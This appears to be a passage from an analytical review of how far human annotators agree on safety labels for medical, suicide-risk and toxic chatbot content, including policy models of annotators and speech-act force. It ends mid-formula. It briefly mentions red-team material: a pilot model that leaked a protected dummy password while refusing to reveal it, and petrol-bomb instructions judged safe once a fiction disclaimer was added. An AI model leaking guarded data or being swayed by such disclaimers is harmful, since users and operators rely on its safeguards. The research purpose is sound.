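A guard for medical conversations first has to recognise a medical question. Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, collected 1,417 post titles from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for help and 1,500 from elsewhere on the site. A nurse practitioner in the Scottish health service labelled them as non-medical, non-serious, serious or critical, and three crowdworkers labelled each item in a subset. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether a query was medical, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but alpha fell to 0.52 on how serious it was. Their combined labels matched the nurse's at 0.86 on whether a query was medical but only 0.58 on seriousness. The nurse rated "Feeling I might faint at any moment, dizzyness, lightheadedness" as critical, but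 someone without medical training might easily rate it as less serious.

Specialists have judged suicide risk consistently from a few online posts. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, studied people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for those struggling with suicidal thoughts or worried about someone else. Four specialists in suicide assessment read the posts of 245 users and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Alpha averaged 0.81 across the pairs of specialists. Crowdworkers, who first had to pass a test on seven clear examples, rated 865 users and reached 0.55. On the 245 users whom both groups rated, the crowd's consensus matched the specialists' for 123, or half. About two thirds of the crowd's errors overstated the risk. For instance, the crowd rated 51 of the specialists'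 115 moderate-risk users as severe.

Two of the specialists had long instructions that listed risk factors, and their alpha was 0.84. The two who had only short definitions and their own training reached 0.77. Shing and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the longer instructions, but each condition had only one pair, so the gap could just as well come from differences between the annotators.

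More recent figures for psychiatrists are higher. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes 516 posts from the same forum that one psychiatrist graded on four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt. To check the definitions, three psychiatrists from one hospital department independently graded 20 of the posts. Weighted kappa for each pair was between 0.94 and 0.96, although each pair gave different grades to two or three of the 20 posts. Those grades always differed by one level, which the weighting counts a ninth as much as a difference of three levels.

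The choice of posts probably raised agreement too. The team favoured posts for levels of the scale that had fewer examples, and about two thirds of the posts ended up at the lowest or highest level. Only 10.5% were at the second level, passive thoughts of suicide, so a random sample of 20 would contain about two. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their check can show little about the boundary between passive thoughts and active planning, which was also the hardest for models. They claim only that psychiatrists other than the author can use the definitions.

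Annotators have agreed less on some related tasks. *RSD-15K* (2025), another dataset on suicide risk, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 and attributes it partly to detailed rules and the annotators' similar backgrounds. For *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system for counselling services, three psychology students reached only 0.51 to 0.57 on three trial batches, even after training. For *DepreSym* (2023), which concerns symptoms of depression, a psychologist and two computer scientists judged whether a sentence gave information about the writer's own state in relation to a symptom. Their alpha was 0.32 on the first few symptoms and 0.60 over all 21.

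In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot. Three other psychologists, who could see the earlier conversation, then labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. They were unanimous on 94.4% of the messages, yet alpha was 0.57. Farinhas and colleagues attribute the low alpha to category imbalance, since 96.3% of the messages were safe.

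That arithmetic is correct, but the imbalance also hides how much the psychologists disagreed about danger. They split on about 64 messages, meaning at least one of them saw a risk in each, while only about 42 messages received a final label of unsafe. Even if all of those unsafe labels were unanimous, the three agreed on only about 42 of the roughly 106 messages that any of them flagged.

### Physicians grading health replies

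Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer health questions. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation, a reply and one criterion, and decided whether the reply met the criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders.

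Once chance is taken into account, the physicians agreed less well than their 22.5% split rate suggests. They decided that a reply met the criterion 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. By that rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4. The physicians split most often, on 30% of cases, over whether a reply had properly sought missing context. They split on 26% of cases about emergency referrals and on 19% about hedging.

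Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, and dropping the votes of seven outliers barely changed the split rate. The criterion accounted for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency that depends on the particular case. This overstates the inconsistency. Their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies, which both physicians may have noticed and agreed on.

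A separate panel of physicians had tagged some of the conversations for uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Apparently, physicians can agree that a reply handles an open medical question well, but they fill in missing facts about a patient differently. However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

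No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how consistently each one would grade. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of the disagreement between them would come from that inconsistency rather than from different interpretations.

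*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two groups of physicians who graded replies from 23 model runs on 250 cases. Agreement was substantial but uneven. The cases with the least agreement often involved replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or who should avoid a drug. A physician who infers the missing warning may give the reply credit for it, while one who grades only what is written will not. Patients in Toerien's neurology clinics similarly had to decide whether to read more into a doctor's general remark about a treatment.

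Abercrombie and Rieser also collected replies to their queries from Amazon's Alexa and a research chatbot, and added the top-rated answers from Reddit. Crowdworkers and a nurse labelled the replies as giving no information, general information, recommendations, or a treatment or diagnosis. The crowdworkers agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.59. Their combined labels matched the nurse's at 0.79, but individual crowdworkers matched hers at only 0.32. These figures are difficult to reconcile, because if the crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other and their combined labels agreed well with the nurse's, a typical individual should have come closer to hers. The low figure may be partly due to how it was calculated.

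### Clinicians judging replies to people in distress

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users with serious mental health problems. Their agreement on whether a reply was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no figure corrected for chance. The correction depends on the share of undesirable replies, and the range would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

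Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much stronger agreement. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Six experienced clinicians from Spring Health, the mental health company that employs most of the team, rated the chatbots' behaviour, with three rating each conversation. They rated five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human care, as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases.

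The most common disagreement between two of the clinicians was between the best and worst ratings (27.5% of disagreements). The rating form probably explains some of this. Clinicians answered 30 specific items, and the most serious failing determined the rating for each aspect. For confirming risk, a chatbot could earn the top rating if it clearly asked about suicidal thoughts, but it got the bottom rating if it didn't ask when it should have. Two clinicians could therefore give the highest and lowest ratings to the same chatbot because they disagreed about whether a vague question counted as asking.

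Other clinicians have agreed far less. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was at a given point in a conversation. The correlation between two people's ratings of the same item was 0.41. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between items, was 0.31.

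The lowest agreement was among three certified psychiatrists. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked them to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale with written descriptions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. The ICC still ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood.

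For boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, because hardly any explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another accepted replies that suggested professional help, and mostly gave scores between 3 and 5. Almost every reply therefore received conflicting scores, while pairing scores at random would sometimes have matched two of the strict psychiatrist's 2s. The negative alpha therefore doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

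The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues emphasize this pattern because disagreement was greatest on the topics where mistakes are most dangerous. The difference in disagreement between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small, about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

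Two groups of trained clinicians rated similar material, yet agreement was 0.77 in one group and less than 0.3 in the other. Bentley and colleagues asked about specific behaviour, whereas Jafari and colleagues asked for grades on broad qualities such as empathy. Bentley's raters worked for the same company and received feedback during the work. Jafari's team deliberately recruited raters from different specialities and schools of thought. The replies they rated may also have lowered their agreement. Each psychiatrist's average score was between 3.6 and 4.2, so most of the replies were decent, and an ICC tends to be low when the items differ little. These explanations are compatible, and neither study was designed to separate them.

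### Toxic and unsafe text

Lay annotators do most of the labelling for general guardrails. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) tested them on Singlish, an English creole from Singapore, by recruiting 95 workers to label 11,997 online comments in seven categories, with three workers per comment. All three workers agreed on 95.5% of comments for self-harm, 70.6% for hatefulness and 67.3% for toxicity. They agreed on whether a comment was unsafe at all in only 52.9% of cases. Foo and Khoo say that the workers tended to call too many comments unsafe. Disagreements in individual categories also add up, because a comment is unsafe if it belongs to any of the seven.

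The 95.5% unanimity is weak evidence of reliable labeling because comments that encourage self-harm were very rare. If three workers had each flagged a random 1.5% of the comments, they would have been unanimous on about 96%. The workers may have done much better than that, but unanimity alone can't show it. Their verdicts on safety also matched those of three language models 94.1% of the time, but Foo and Khoo counted only comments on which the workers all agreed with one another and the models did too. Those 3,332 comments were 28% of the total and presumably excluded most of the difficult ones.

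For *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked six annotators to grade the severity of harmful replies in 200 samples, with at least three annotators per sample. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, was 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha was higher, at 0.67, because it gave less weight to disagreements between neighbouring grades. Yin and colleagues consider this similar to the agreement reported for yes-or-no labels in earlier safety benchmarks such as WildGuard.

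*CourtGuard* reports higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.786 among three annotators who applied the MLCommons policy to models' replies under nine kinds of attack.

Three labels per item give little indication of how a wider public would divide. Suppose one person in five would object to a comment. Three people chosen at random would all accept it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), making it look uncontested. Even if the public were evenly divided, three people would agree a quarter of the time. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations with chatbots, uses much larger pools of raters to address this problem. Jafari and colleagues note that its makers found substantial disagreement, which the raters' demographic characteristics helped to predict. A majority label can therefore depend on who rated the item.

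### Comparing the results

The table gives the main figures. All of them concern agreement between annotators, before anyone combined their labels.

| Source | Annotators | What they judged | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and Rieser | Crowdworkers, 3 per item | Whether a query is medical; how serious it is | Subset of 2,917 queries | α 0.66; 0.52 |
| Abercrombie and Rieser | Crowdworkers, 3 per item | Whether a reply is medical; what kind of help it gives | Subset of replies | α 0.62; 0.59 |
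| Shing and colleagues | 4 specialists | Suicide risk, four levels | 245 users | α 0.81 |
| Shing and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Suicide risk, four levels | 865 users | α 0.55 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Suicide risk, four levels | 20 posts | Weighted κ 0.94–0.96 |
| Farinhas and colleagues | 3 psychologists | Safe, self-harm or harm to others | 1,134 messages | 94.4% unanimous; α 0.57 |
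| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians, usually 2 per case | Whether a reply meets a criterion | 29,511 cases | Split on 22.5% |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Whether a reply is desirable | Over 1,800 replies reviewed | 71–77% |
| Bentley and colleagues | Clinicians, 3 per conversation | Five aspects of safety, four ratings | 90 conversations | 74.7% unanimous; α 0.77 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* | 27 clinicians | How concerning the chatbot's behaviour is | 488 ratings | ICC 0.31 |
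| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities, five-point scales | 360 replies | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| Foo and Khoo | Lay workers, 3 per comment | Whether a comment is unsafe | 11,997 comments | 52.9% unanimous |
| Yin and colleagues | 6 annotators, at least 3 per item | Severity of harm | 200 samples | Fleiss' κ 0.53; α 0.67 |
| *CourtGuard* | 3 annotators | Replies under the MLCommons policy | Nine sets of replies | κ 0.786 |

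The last column can't be used to rank the rows because the studies measured agreement in different ways and on different items. Bentley's 74.7% is how often three clinicians all agreed, while OpenAI's 71–77% is how often two people agreed, which is easier to achieve. The comparable figure for any two of Bentley's clinicians is 83%. The weighted kappa of Krishnan and colleagues counts small differences as partial disagreements, whereas Fleiss' kappa counts them in full. Even two alphas are not strictly comparable if one team's items were easier or its categories rarer.

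Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Shing's specialists agreed with one another much more than the crowdworkers did, using the same scale on similar posts. Expertise evidently helped, though the specialists were also volunteers who cared about the task, and the crowdworkers had less reason to read carefully. But expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. The psychology students who worked on *PsyGUARD* agreed no more than Shing's crowdworkers, and Jafari's psychiatrists seem to have agreed much less. Professional training may teach people to recognise the same warning signs in a patient's words without teaching them to agree on how a chatbot should reply.

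In Abercrombie and Rieser's data, agreement on queries was higher for the yes-or-no label of whether a query was medical (alpha 0.66) than for the full graded scale (0.52). For replies, the gap was only 0.03. They made both sets of yes-or-no labels by merging the grades, so the crowdworkers never answered a separate yes-or-no question.

This pattern does not hold in every study. HealthBench's physicians judged only whether a reply met a criterion, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was modest. Bentley's clinicians chose among four ratings and agreed much more. A yes-or-no question gives annotators fewer ways to differ, but it also turns a slight difference in judgment into complete disagreement when an item is near the threshold. Two people might both consider Reply B (which reports that people on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol) very mild medical advice. They would give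 it the same low grade on a severity scale, but if asked whether it is a violation, one might say yes and the other no.

High agreement is good evidence of a clear category only if the items were hard enough to test it. Most of the messages that Farinhas's psychologists read were plainly safe, and most of Krishnan's posts were at one end of the scale or the other. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over those in between. Some of this pattern was built into the method, because they measured quality partly by the same votes, but a weaker version remained when they left out the case in question. A policy writer who wants to know whether "personalized" is a usable word should therefore ask annotators about replies like B, even though kappa will be lower.

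Shared training can also produce agreement that outsiders would not reproduce. Annotators who practise together learn how their team treats awkward cases, and some of what they learn is never written into the policy. Krishnan and colleagues skipped practice sessions to test whether the written definitions alone were enough. However, their psychiatrists worked in the same department and may already have shared a way of reading such posts. Agreement through training may be satisfactory for a company, as long as the classifier learns from the same team's labels. It is less satisfactory if other people have to apply the policy, or if users want to know what it means.

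Adjudication conceals disagreement more completely. After their trial batches, *PsyGUARD*'s annotators and experts discussed the items on which one person had differed and revised the categories. This is a sensible way to improve a policy, but once a team has settled an item in discussion, its final label looks the same as one that everybody chose from the start. If a team measures agreement on items it has already discussed, the result mainly shows that the discussion succeeded.

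### How far the figures bear on force

Few of these researchers asked about force directly. Their results show that competent people often disagree about safety labels, but don't explain why. Two annotators may disagree about suicide risk, for example, because they predict different things about what the writer will do next, even if both understand what the writer was doing in the post.

Abercrombie and Rieser's labels for replies come closest. Reply A, which states that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, would count as general information. Reply C, which tells the user to take paracetamol instead, would count as a recommendation or perhaps as treatment. An alpha of 0.59 among crowdworkers suggests that such distinctions are usable but far from obvious. But the scale comes from a set of risk levels for medical chatbots, so a crowdworker could have chosen a label by how dangerous the reply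 seemed. This alpha also covers all the boundaries between labels, including the easy one between medical information and none.

The nurse's labels show how much interpretation the task involves. She labelled the reply "i bet you're fine" as a diagnosis. Many people would call this casual guess reassurance, but someone with worrying symptoms could well take it as a verdict on their health. A classifier trained on her labels correctly classified only 7 of the 70 replies she had labelled as recommendations. It classified 47 as treatment or diagnosis and 16 as general information. The model was small by today's standards and was trained on few recommendations, so these errors are weak evidence that the category itself is unclear.

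Yin's severity rubric also covers force, distinguishing replies that discuss a harmful act from those that give instructions for it or endorse it. But the grade depends on six other considerations, including how many people the harm would affect and how graphic the description is. Two annotators could agree that a reply was an instruction and still grade it differently, only because they disagreed about how detailed it was.

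Jafari and colleagues suspect that their psychiatrists disagreed about suicide partly because they differed on how directive a chatbot should be. That is a disagreement about which speech act the chatbot should have performed, rather than about the force of its reply. Two psychiatrists can agree that a reply firmly instructs a suicidal user to call a helpline, yet one may score it low because she would have asked a question first.

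## What annotators disagree about

Reply B tells a user on warfarin that people taking it are usually told to use paracetamol. Two annotators may label this reply differently because they disagree about its force, or because one of them clicked the wrong box, believes that paracetamol is dangerous with warfarin, takes "advice" to include information, or thinks that adults should be free to hear whatever they ask about. Low agreement alone therefore can't establish the third premise of the argument about guardrail labels, that competent annotators split because force is sometimes unsettled.

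### Sorting disagreements by cause

One way to test the premise is to record the cause of each disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews several attempts, including one by Sandri and colleagues (2023), who sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was dominant. But "subjectivity" could cover both disputes about force, such as whether a remark was a joke, and other disputes, such as whether jokes like that are acceptable.

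Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, give a more detailed count. Their annotators read Reddit comments in their original threads and answered a series of questions about what each comment implied. The team then examined 47 English comments that all three annotators agreed had a toxic implication, and sorted the remaining disagreements. Here are the results for two of the questions:

| | Is the implication positive, neutral or negative? | Is it about a situation, a quality or behaviour? |
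|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 55% | 38% |
| Someone made an error | 21% | 11% |
| The different answers were all correct | 2% | 23% |
| Perspectives differed, but each reading was valid | 6% | 15% |
| The team could not explain the clash in these ways | 15% | 13% |

Errors explained most of the disagreement on the first question, but on the second, annotators had often picked out different things that were equally true of the comment. The annotators sorted their own disagreements after seeing one another's answers, which may have made them generous about what counted as valid. The sample also leaves out comments on which they disagreed about whether there was any toxic implication, a question closer to the decision a guard has to make.

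The scheme behind these questions separates the proposition a comment conveys from the writer's attitude to it, such as believing, wanting or intending it. A threat, for example, expresses an intention to make something bad happen to someone. The distinction resembles Searle's F(p), in which a force F applies to a content p. But Schouten and colleagues sorted only the disagreements about the proposition, so we can learn little about force from their count.

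### Inferring each annotator's rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to work out which rules each annotator follows. They distinguish three causes of disagreement. Operational failures occur when annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, and developers should respond with better training. Policy ambiguity arises when the policy's wording leaves room for interpretation, and developers should make the wording clearer. Value pluralism arises when people hold different views about what is harmful, and developers should deliberate about whose views to include.

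Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The team therefore builds an "annotator policy model", which predicts one person's or one language model's labels from simple features of the text. It does so in four steps:

1. GPT-4o goes through BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies, and lists words and phrases relevant to safety.
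2. The team removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
3. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare them, measures how similar each text is to each concept. The closest concepts get a 1 and the others a 0, with about ten 1s per text.
4. For each annotator, the team fits a small model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the 1s and 0s.

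The small model comes in two versions. One is a logistic regression:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), with every w ≥ 0

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, each w is the weight this annotator seems to give it, and σ turns the total into a probability. The starting value b is normally negative, so a text counts as safe until enough worrying concepts appear. The other version is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if it matches any of them. One rule fitted to GPT-4o's labels is "weaponry" alone, and another is "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

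The team first used five language models, all now old, as annotators. The policy models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of each annotator's labels on new texts from the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The rule lists were worse at finding unsafe texts, and on WildGuardMix they caught only 48% to 62% of the texts the annotator had labelled unsafe.

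Any two of the five annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails samples. An annotator's own policy model therefore predicted its labels no better, on the whole, than another annotator's labels would have, so it is risky to read much into small differences between two policy models. Some of those differences will come from poor fit. The disagreements are also weak evidence for the third premise, because the annotators had to label each text "safe" or "unsafe" without being given a policy, and so could hardly disagree about how to apply one.

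Two further tests are more encouraging. In the first, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The policy models recovered the difference from the labels alone. In the second, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the features that a policy model had relied on, and the team checked whether the annotator also changed its verdict. The policy models and annotators agreed on a majority of the edited texts, but some of the edits made agreement easy. One changed instructions for posting a bomb to a friend into instructions for posting a gift, which almost any annotator would accept. The test shows that the policy models found features that matter to safety, but it is weaker evidence that they found the rules of one particular annotator.

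### What the DICES raters did differently

The team then studied human judgments, using a part of DICES in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, for a total of 43,050 labels. It drew up 54 new concepts for this dataset, some of which describe conduct, such as "user: seeking information" and "model: changing the subject". It fitted a rule list to each rater's labels and compared each list with one fitted to safety experts' labels.

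Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure because the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected when it asked follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts had accepted both kinds of response. The team attributes these two patterns to policy ambiguity, because the policy had no clear rule for such responses.

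The team fitted rule lists to the majority votes of demographic groups to look for value pluralism. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials judged the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which raters with a college education labelled unsafe and those with a high school education or less labelled safe.

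The tea example is close to the warfarin replies, and the disagreement over it is hard to attribute to values. The two groups may have known different things about coughs, or one may have taken the example as medical advice and the other as small talk. The rule that picked out the case does not help explain the disagreement, because it combines false claims, misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a chatbot refusing to comply, but includes nothing about advice. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their method can find what annotators disagree on but not why, and they do not claim that group membership causes anyone's labels.

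### Where force belongs

A disagreement about force is not an operational failure if both annotators understood the task. It looks more like policy ambiguity, which Oesterling and colleagues illustrate with a ban on "offensive language" that does not address quoting such language for educational purposes. In that example, everyone can see that the writer is quoting, so adding a sentence to the policy would settle the matter. But even if a policy clearly prohibited recommendations and permitted information, annotators would still have to decide which of the two Reply B is.

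Annotators of FairPrism, a dataset of stereotyping and demeaning text, agreed poorly on the sentence "Keep your daughters locked up!" *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* explains that the sentence is a directive and that FairPrism's definitions do not clearly cover directives. This may well be right, but the problem is then vague wording. The annotators could all have recognised the directive and still disagreed about whether the definitions applied to it.

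The DICES raters who objected to a change of subject may show the opposite mistake. Two raters can agree that a chatbot must not endorse false claims but disagree about whether it tacitly accepts one by cheerfully changing the subject. A clearer rule against endorsement would not help them, because they disagree about what the chatbot did.

Differences in values are also hard to isolate. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry, since clarifying a policy can mean choosing between people's values. Their example is an instruction to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody could make precise without taking sides. Judgments of force can depend on values too. An annotator who thinks companies should be held responsible for what their users do next may be readier to read Reply B as a recommendation. Such differences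 in values need not be demographic. Jafari and colleagues describe the disagreement among their psychiatrists as normative and based on professional frameworks, and contrast it with demographic disagreement.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) offers a scheme that better accommodates force. It lists five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Ambiguity means that the instructions don't determine the label, and impossibility means that the item doesn't contain enough information. If Reply B has a definite force that only the rest of the conversation would reveal, a dataset that shows the reply alone makes the task impossible in this sense. But if its force is indeterminate, no amount of information would settle it, and none of the five sources quite describes the problem.

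### Features that record only what a text mentions

Annotator policy models have particular difficulty with force. Oesterling and colleagues designed the concepts to record what is present in a text and leave its interpretation to the annotators. This is a sensible way to compare annotators, but a policy model has to give two replies the same label if they have the same features. The 483 concepts include "advice" and "instruction", but the embedding model assigns them by similarity, which may depend more on the topic than on what the writer is doing. One of the 54 concepts for DICES covers a chatbot that is "instructive or informative", so Reply A, which informs, and Reply C, which instructs, would both receive it.

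Threats show how much a list of concepts can miss. The annotation guidelines for *MuTox* (2024), a dataset of toxic speech, give the example "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". Read literally, the sentence expresses concern, and a list of concepts such as weapons and violence might contain nothing that matches it. The DICES list does include "threats of violence", and the language model that assigned those concepts might apply that one here. But then the model's label would replace each annotator's own reading of the sentence's force, and any disagreement among them about whether it was a threat would look like a disagreement about how bad threats are.

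A smaller problem is that the weights can't be negative, so no concept can make a policy model rate a text as safer. The model therefore has no direct way to learn that an annotator excuses a slur in quotation marks or advice with a disclaimer. The team could add quotation and direct use as separate concepts, as it did for refusing and complying, but someone would have to think of the distinction first.

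### Recording several judgments

Policy models are meant to recover the reasons behind a single label. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes collecting more than one label. Evaluators record separately whether a response did the task, whether it complied with the policy, whether it carries a visible risk and whether it refused appropriately. A policy specialist and a linguist may judge the same response, since the specialist knows the rule and the linguist can identify a quotation or an indirect request.

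Evaluators first record their judgments without having to agree. An adjudicator then assigns each disagreement to one of four sources:

- a coding error or a confusing codebook
- missing or different context
- a defect in the item, such as ambiguous wording
- a conflict between criteria, or an unclear boundary in the policy or the categories

If the adjudicator can't settle an item, it stays in the dataset as an ambiguous case. This is useful for labeling force, because an item like Reply B doesn't have to get a label that looks as firm as any other. Reynolds also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who found that some disagreements about what a text implies persisted even with more context or more ratings. Requiring a single label for such items would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

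A pilot tested the procedure on 18 short items and three small language models, which produced 54 outputs. In one item, a model that had to protect a dummy password refused to reveal it but repeated it while explaining the refusal. An annotator judging force would say the model only mentioned the password and did not comply with the request to disclose it, while an annotator judging confidentiality would say it leaked the password. Reynolds argues that both judgments are correct, and that they conflict only when someone has to combine them into one verdict. Two annotators who labeled that output differently might therefore disagree only about which judgment the label was supposed to record.

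Another item gave models two conflicting instructions, then a request to follow "the previous instruction." Reynolds had expected the models to point out the ambiguity, but two followed the first instruction and one followed the second. He attributed this to a lack of capability when he labeled the item, but he now doubts that label and has left the item for independent review.

Reynolds acknowledges that he wrote the items, decided the expected behaviour and labelled all the outputs himself, so the pilot can't show how often people disagree, let alone why. The comparison with a language model as judge has the same weakness. None of the six combinations of judge and instructions gave the "partial" label to more than two of the eleven outputs that Reynolds had labelled partial successes. The judge that agreed with him most often about task success reached that agreement by almost never using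 the "partial" label.

### An experiment that would isolate force

Reynolds's items include a pair that is meant to vary force. One version asks whether a quoted command is an instruction or a quotation, and the other urgently tells the model to carry out the command. But the correct response changes too, from classifying the words to obeying them, and Reynolds acknowledges that all nine of his pairs have this flaw. The warfarin replies are no better matched, because Reply A gives a reason but no alternative, while replies B and C name paracetamol but give no reason. A closer pair would be:

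- "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. The usual alternative is paracetamol."
- "Don't take ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Take the usual alternative, paracetamol."

Both versions contain the same facts about the drugs. The second also conveys that the speaker thinks the user should act on them, but that is part of its force. Before the experiment, a separate group could report what they learned about the drugs from each version, and researchers could then discard badly matched pairs.

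Each annotator would see one version of a pair, chosen at random, with the conversation and policy text the same for both versions. Annotators would first say whether the reply informs, recommends or instructs, and could choose more than one because an utterance may have several forces. They would then say whether it breaks the policy. Another group would answer only the policy question, because asking about force may lead people to consider it when they otherwise wouldn't. Annotators would label some items again weeks later to measure how often they contradict themselves.

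| Answers about what the reply does | Answers about the policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Split the same way | Force |
| Agree | Split | Policy wording, values or beliefs about the facts |
| Split | Agree | The dispute about force makes no difference |
| Change when the item comes back | Change too | Slips or unstable judgments |

The results would also give a rough estimate of how much disagreement about force adds to disagreement about the policy. Suppose 1,000 pairs of annotators each judge the same reply. In 600 pairs, the annotators agree about its force, and 60 of these pairs (10%) disagree about the policy. In the other 400, they disagree about its force, and 200 of these pairs (50%) disagree about the policy. If disagreeing about force made no difference, about 100 of the 1,000 pairs would disagree about the policy, but 260 do. The extra 160 are about 60% of the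 policy disagreements.

That figure would still not prove that force was the cause, because an annotator who dislikes a reply may call it a recommendation to justify rejecting it. But the versions are assigned at random, so if annotators mark more violations for the imperative version than for its partner, the reply's wording must have made the difference. Researchers could then check whether the answers about force changed too. To separate disagreements over vague policy wording from disagreements over values, they could repeat the experiment with a policy that explicitly bans recommendations. Any splits that disappeared would have come from the original policy's wording.

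One of Oesterling and colleagues' failed edits accidentally produced two texts that gave the same information but presented it differently. GPT-4o was supposed to make instructions for a petrol bomb safe, but it left them intact and added a note that the description was fictional and nobody should try it. When GPT-4o then annotated the edited text, it changed its verdict from unsafe to safe. This single example can't show whether it was responding to the change in illocutionary force or merely to a reassuring phrase.

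The study of use and mention by Gligorić and colleagues comes closer to the full design. It covered 1,826 pairs, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply that argued against it, often repeating some of its words. Language models judged separately whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language and whether it was itself hateful or false. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech when it mistook mention for use, compared with 4.5% when it correctly identified mention. Difficult texts could have caused both mistakes, and the paired texts differed in much more than force, sharing an average of only 3.4 consecutive words.

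The same figures also suggest a limit to what force can explain. GPT-4 still accepted about 84% of the counterspeech that it misread as use. If human annotators behave similarly, many of their disagreements about force will not lead to different policy labels.

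## How disagreement limits a classifier and its measured accuracy

A guard has to give each reply a single verdict. When annotators split over a reply, any verdict will contradict some of their labels. How much this lowers accuracy depends on how evenly they split, how many replies they split over, and what the guard is supposed to match.

### The best possible match

Suppose a share p of annotators would call a certain reply unsafe. If the guard also calls it unsafe, it matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p. If it calls the reply safe, it matches with probability 1 − p. The guard does best by choosing the more popular verdict, so the limit for a whole test is:

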